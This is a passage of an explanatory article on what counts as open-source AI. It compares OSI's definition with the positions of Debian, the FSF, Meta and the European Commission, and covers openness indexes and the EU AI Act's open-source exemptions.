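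Openly licensed data is scarcer. In June 2025, EleutherAI, which had made The Pile, and its partners released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They used it to train Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens. Comma scored about 42% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 35% for the first Llama model of the same size. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, Comma scored 63% and Llama 76%. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens of undisclosed data, scored 77% on MMLU.

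The French company Pleias has assembled a larger collection, Common Corpus, with about 2 trillion tokens in many languages. The models it has trained on this corpus are small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

| Model | Largest version | Can others get the data? | Is all of the text openly licensed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 12 billion parameters | Not all of it lawfully | No |
| Pleias 1.0 (2024) | 3 billion | Yes | Yes, as far as its makers could tell |
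| Comma (2025) | 7 billion | Yes | Yes, as far as its makers could tell |
| Apertus (2025) | 70 billion | Yes, by running the scripts | No |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 32 billion | Yes | No |

The caveat about Pleias and Comma is needed because people sometimes post other people's work under an open licence, and no one can check millions of documents by hand.

Judging by the 2025 results, OSI's warning about a tiny niche is therefore fair if training data must be openly licensed, though that niche already includes models that would have been competitive in 2023. The warning is a much less convincing objection to Johnston's proposal, which Olmo 3 could meet and Apertus probably could too, if working scripts count as access.

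Even Pythia fails the stricter test. In the discussion of the working groups' report, one participant who opposed any data requirement pointed out that The Pile, Pythia's training dataset, contains works without open licences, so none of the language models the groups studied would count as open source. Ferraioli accepted that Pythia would fail, but thought OLMo would pass because the Allen Institute had put its dataset, Dolma, under an open licence. Another member replied that nobody had checked the licences of everything in Dolma. The reply is right, because a licence on a collection covers only what the compiler owns, and the institute doesn't own the web pages.

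### What Debian and the Free Software Foundation have decided

The strictest published standard is the Software Freedom Conservancy's October 2024 statement, *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming*, which called for all training data to be identified and public under a free software licence. The statement covers only programming assistants and is expressly not a definition. It also says that people should use the ideal system only to write free software. A licence with that restriction would fail OSI's "any purpose" rule. Kühn admitted a few days later to not knowing whether freely licensed data is the only way to respect users' rights, and expected a good answer to take at least a decade.

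The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which wrote the original four freedoms, agrees with OSI that training data is not source code in the usual sense. But FOSS Force quotes the FSF's position that a machine-learning application is not free "unless all its training data" and the related scripts respect users' freedoms. According to a quotation in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, the FSF would still call an application trained on medical records nonfree, but using it could be "ethically excusable". An OSI supporter in that thread saw this as very close to OSI's view, though OSI would call the same application open source.

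The FSF has maintained this position. In its slides for FOSDEM 2025, it said that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain models from scratch. In an April 2026 post quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree*, its licensing manager listed "complete training inputs" among the things users need to control their computing.

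Debian came close to a formal vote on this question. In April 2025, Zhou proposed in *General Resolution* (2025) that models released without their original training data or training program be kept out of "main", the part of Debian's archive reserved for free software. Eight developers backed the proposal, which left open whether such models could go into the separate "non-free" section. Its appendix acknowledged that such models might still satisfy OSI's definition. One practical objection was that the raw data would be expensive and difficult to host, since for a model like Olmo 3 it would take up many terabytes.

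Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May, writing in *Re: withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was "underprepared to vote" and that a better version might need a couple of months. Debian's index of votes lists it as withdrawn. In August 2026, Debian voted on whether its contributors may use AI tools. The winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools, and has no rule on whether a model's training data must be released for the model to count as free software.

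## Who may call a model open source?

No outside group can control what a company calls its model the way Debian controls what goes into its own archive. OSI holds no trademark on the words "open source" and doesn't certify AI systems, so it depends on developers, buyers and lawmakers choosing to follow its definition. Meta is the best-known developer that has refused to follow it.

### Meta and Llama

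Meta lets anyone download the parameters of its Llama models for free and calls the models open source. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source AI "the world's best shot" at using the technology to create economic opportunity and security for everyone, according to Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*.

Meta's Llama licences restrict who may use the models and for what purposes. Later versions keep Llama 2's limit of 700 million monthly users, above which a company has to ask Meta for permission. Every user must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which forbids some purposes. Llama 4's licence also gives people who live in the European Union, and companies based there, no rights to its multimodal models, which process images as well as text.

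The user limit affects only a handful of very large companies, but the European exclusion shuts out far more people. Both restrictions conflict with the freedom to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. They also weaken the freedom to share, since the person who receives a copy may have no right to use it. Meta doesn't disclose its data sources either, so Llama would fail the OSAID even if its licence complied.

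The Open Source Initiative objects that such restrictions also defeat the reason lawmakers favour open source, which is that anyone can build on it. Seth Dobrin, a former chief AI officer of IBM, called Meta's use of the term a "marketing ploy". The Verge's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024) predicted a clash between OSI and Meta. Meta replied that no single definition of open source AI exists.

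The serious disagreement about what counts as open source AI is over training data, and it doesn't help Llama much. OSI, the Free Software Foundation and Debian all reject licences that shut out large companies or Europeans, and they did so for software long before the debate about AI.

### OSI's threshold

OSI treats open source as a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't. In a 2025 talk, Maffulli compared this to Linux and BSD, two operating system families with quite different licences that both qualify as open source. OSI uses a separate term, "open weights", for models that come with little more than their parameters. The lawyer Heather Meeker published a definition of that term in 2023.

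A pass-or-fail definition saves people from reading licences. If a model is accurately labelled open source, a start-up knows that it may use the model, and so may any company that later buys the start-up. But the definition doesn't distinguish models that nearly qualify from those that fall far short. BLOOM's developers published most of what OSI asks for, Microsoft published little beyond Phi-2's parameters, and neither model qualifies. The term "open weights" is no more precise, because people apply it both to DeepSeek's R1, which has the permissive MIT licence, and to Llama, whose licence restricts some uses.

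The Open Source Initiative's argument against open weights is also hard to reconcile with its argument about data. In its explanation of open weights, OSI says that parameters alone limit outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning". Yet when critics asked for the training data, OSI answered that fine-tuning is how developers normally change a model. The two statements are compatible only if training code and a description of the data make deeper changes possible, which OSI's validation phase didn't test.

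### Grading the components

White and colleagues' Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes. An "Open Model" includes the architecture, the final parameters and basic documentation. "Open Tooling" adds the code for training, testing and running the model, and "Open Science" adds the datasets and a research paper, among other things. Every component except the datasets needs an open licence, so a developer can't make up for a restrictive licence by publishing more components.

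The European Open Source AI Index is more fine-grained, rating each model on 15 features grouped under availability, documentation and access. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who run the index, compare openness to press freedom, which researchers also measure by combining several factors.

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld use OLMo, whose training data and code are public, and Llama 3.3 as examples of opposite ends of the scale of openness. They write that very little of Llama is open except the parameters, "the most inscrutable component". In the index of 27 August 2026, OLMo is fourth of 123 entries and Llama 3.3 is 112th. (The list appears to run from most to least open, since it ends with Lumo, which the index's news page calls the least open "open" assistant.) Both developers call their models open source, and Dingemanse and Liesenfeld conclude that "Only one of them is", a pass-or-fail verdict,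 even though they argue that simple definitions are inadequate.

The index makes it easy to spot a developer who publishes a model's parameters and discloses nothing else. But the licence is only one of many features it covers, so a model with a restrictive licence can still rank high. BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version of BLOOM, ranks third even though its licence forbids certain uses. A company that chose a model by rank could pick BLOOMZ and then discover that the licence forbids its planned use.

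At the other end of the index, a model from LLM360 named Crystal is 111th, just above Llama 3.3. It appears to be CrystalCoder, one of the five models that passed OSI's test. The index grew out of a list of models tuned to follow instructions, so LLM360 may have lost points for what it published about the tuning. A reader could not tell from the ranking alone that OSI counts CrystalCoder as open source and rejects the whole Llama family.

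### Doing without a new definition

Amanda Brock, who heads the British industry body OpenUK and once sat on OSI's board, thinks OSI should have left the matter alone. Bruce Perens, who co-founded OSI and wrote the original Open Source Definition, agrees. Neither had changed their mind when FOSS Force interviewed them as the OSAID approached its first anniversary.

Brock argues that a working definition already existed and that adding another has undermined it. As evidence, she cites a Meta-sponsored report that gives its own definitions of open source AI and even of open source software. She would apply existing definitions to the parts of a system they were made for, such as software and data, and write a new one only to fill a gap, perhaps for models. OpenUK avoids the phrase "open source AI" wherever it can.

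Perens points out that OSI wanted an AI definition to reduce open-washing, and that OSI still named open-washing as the problem in its own anniversary report. He adds that most AI companies, especially Meta, haven't accepted OSI's authority. This is rather weak evidence that the definition has failed, since a sound definition can take more than a year to catch on, but it does show that publishing one was not enough to stop open-washing.

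He also argues that an AI that remembers conversations turns its users into contributors, who would have to make their chats public. This seems mistaken for most systems, because developers usually store remembered chats separately from the parameters and can publish a model without the chats. The objection would apply if a developer trained the model on them, but the OSAID allows the developer to describe private data instead of releasing it.

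Brock's approach works well for licences. Anyone can check Llama's terms against the 1998 Open Source Definition and see that they fail, without needing a theory of AI. The approach has more trouble with a model like Mixtral, whose parameters have an Apache licence. The parameters are fine as a component, but judging them as a program requires deciding what their source code is, a question OSI spent two years on.

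### What permissive weights provide

Developers of open-weight models base their case on what users do with them. In the July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that organisations want to fine-tune models on their own data, run them on their own machines and avoid depending on a supplier who can change the model or its price. Downloadable parameters make all of this possible. In August 2025, OpenAI offered users something similar when it released two models under the Apache licence. It described them as "open-weight", the term OSI prefers, but the name it gave them, gpt-oss, suggests open source.

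The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) concedes much of the point, crediting open weights with "immediate value" because adopters are no longer tied to one vendor. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a price advantage, with the best open-weight model costing 60% as much as the closed leader and scoring three points lower on one index.

This view fits most users, most of the time. It leaves out the few people, including auditors and security researchers, who need to know why a model behaves as it does or to remove something it has learned. Their difficulties affect many others, because a fault that nobody can trace in a widely used model ends up in many products. OSI cites figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, where about 200 of more than two million models account for nearly half of all downloads.

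### The European Union's test

The label has its clearest legal effect under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(2) exempts providers from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and instructions for use. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

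The relief doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta would therefore have to meet the full set of duties for that model under any licence.

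Article 2(12) separately exempts AI systems with free and open-source licences from the entire Act, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency rules on things like chatbots and deepfakes.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which licences qualify as open source. A provider loses the relief if it limits a model to research or non-commercial use, sets a threshold on the number of users, or requires separate commercial licences for particular uses. Llama's 700-million-user threshold therefore disqualifies it. Unlike OSI, the Commission accepts narrow, proportionate restrictions meant to protect safety or fundamental rights.

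| | AI Act's relief for general-purpose models | OSAID 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and architecture | Required | Required |
| Training code | Not required | Required in full |
| Training data | A public summary, which every provider owes | A complete description, with sources |
| Restrictions on use | Narrow safety restrictions allowed | None allowed |
| Charging for the model | Ends the relief | No rule against it |
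| Very large models | Excluded if they pose systemic risk | Treated like any other |

The two tests differ most on data. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers accept that an open-source release may reveal little about the training data, so they keep the summary compulsory. The legal term "open source" therefore covers many models that OSI calls open weights.

Jordan Maris, OSI's EU policy analyst, argues that companies building on a model need to know about its data to meet their own obligations on privacy, copyright and bias. The Act exempts developers of open-weight models from giving those companies documentation, even if the developers don't publish the Data Information that would replace it. The exemption makes more sense for models that meet the OSAID, because that information is already public.

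Here is how five models compare. The last column considers only the licence.

| Model | OSI's view | Place in the European index | Would the licence meet the AI Act's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Passed in 2024 | 4 | Yes |
| CrystalCoder | Passed in 2024 | 111, as Crystal | Yes |
| BLOOM | Needs other legal terms | 3, as BLOOMZ | Unclear, because it restricts uses |
| DeepSeek R1 | Not in the 2024 test; training data withheld | 66 | Yes |
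| Llama 3.3 | Llama 2 failed in 2024 | 112 | No |

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems, but did not propose changing the test in Article 53(2). The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a date that the Open Source Initiative's *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* also noted. A company that wrongly relies on the exemption can now be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

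Governments could also use the label when they award funding. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recommends that the EU make the OSAID the minimum for funding and then reward more complete releases, using the Model Openness Framework and a standard from the Digital Public Goods Alliance. This seems sensible, because a funder needs a yes or no to decide who is eligible, and grades give a developer who already qualifies some reason to publish more.

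### Who uses the definition

PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on regulating digital platforms, has built a tool that compares generative AI systems by the OSAID's criteria. The start-up Oumi has published a list of models that it believes comply. According to the forum post *The Open Source AI Definition used in the wild*, PEReN misjudged the commercial restrictions in Llama's licence and later corrected the mistake, while Oumi misread StarCoder2's licence. Licences are the easy part of the definition to check, so mistakes are probably more likely when judging whether a description of training data is complete.

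Most developers don't get as far as applying the definition. Research done with OSI and first presented in October 2025 covered 20,069 models on Hugging Face with the word "open" in their name or metadata. About 29% had an Apache or MIT licence, and 58% had no known licence. Without a licence, a user generally has no clear permission to do anything with a model. The search probably also picked up models that never claimed to be open source, so the figures are better evidence of careless labelling than of deliberate open-washing.

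A second sample covered models from large AI developers. Of Meta's 70 Llama models, 57 had one of the Llama licences and the other 13 were tagged "other". Mistral had used the Apache licence for 33 of its 39 models, and Google had used it for 638 of its 1,050. Companies tended to use their own, more restrictive licences for their largest models and standard licences for smaller or older ones.

Licences may be improving among the most used models. By OSI's count in August 2026, half of the top ten in Mozilla's report had an OSI-approved licence. But when Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases that month, it found that none came with the "data recipe" that, in its words, the OSI definition asks for. The ten criteria printed beneath that finding, however, are those of the Open Source Definition for software, which has no rule about data. Mozilla endorsed the OSAID in 2024, so if even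 its analysts can mix up the two definitions, Brock's worry about confusion has some basis.

Mozilla's result means that the developers of the most prominent models don't publish such information. Some others do, and Mozilla's introduction cites the Swiss consortium behind Apertus with praise for releasing parameters, data and training code. The count predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in the autumn. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 is 82nd in the European index, and nothing in the company's previous releases suggests that it would publish the complete training code and data description that the OSAID requires. Its models are accurately called "open-weight" until it does.

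### Revising the definition

Mozilla is also working on its own account of openness. In 2024, it and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers, builders and policy experts to work out what "open" means for AI. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*, published in August 2026, follows from that work and still treats what meaningful openness requires as unsettled, even though Mozilla endorsed OSI's definition in 2024.

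OSI has been discussing a revision for at least a year. All Things Open (2025), in its programme for *12 Months After OSAID v.1*, promised news of recommendations to OSI's board on "clear and actionable steps toward an updated version". Duane O'Brien then took over as OSI's executive director in April 2026. Vidal (2026), in *OSI brings the State of the Source to All Things Open 2026*, announced a meeting with Duke University on 21 October to help set OSI's research agenda and advance the "practical implementation" of the OSAID.

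The Open Source Initiative (OSI) scheduled its first two "salons" on the definition's future for Raleigh on the same day and Barcelona on 27 October. Participants may repeat what they hear at a salon but not say who said it. This rule might encourage a Meta lawyer or a government official to speak frankly, but it will also make it harder for outsiders to check later claims about what the participants agreed on. OSI has already had trouble over such a claim, about the working groups' votes. Version 1.0 was still the current definition in early December 2026.
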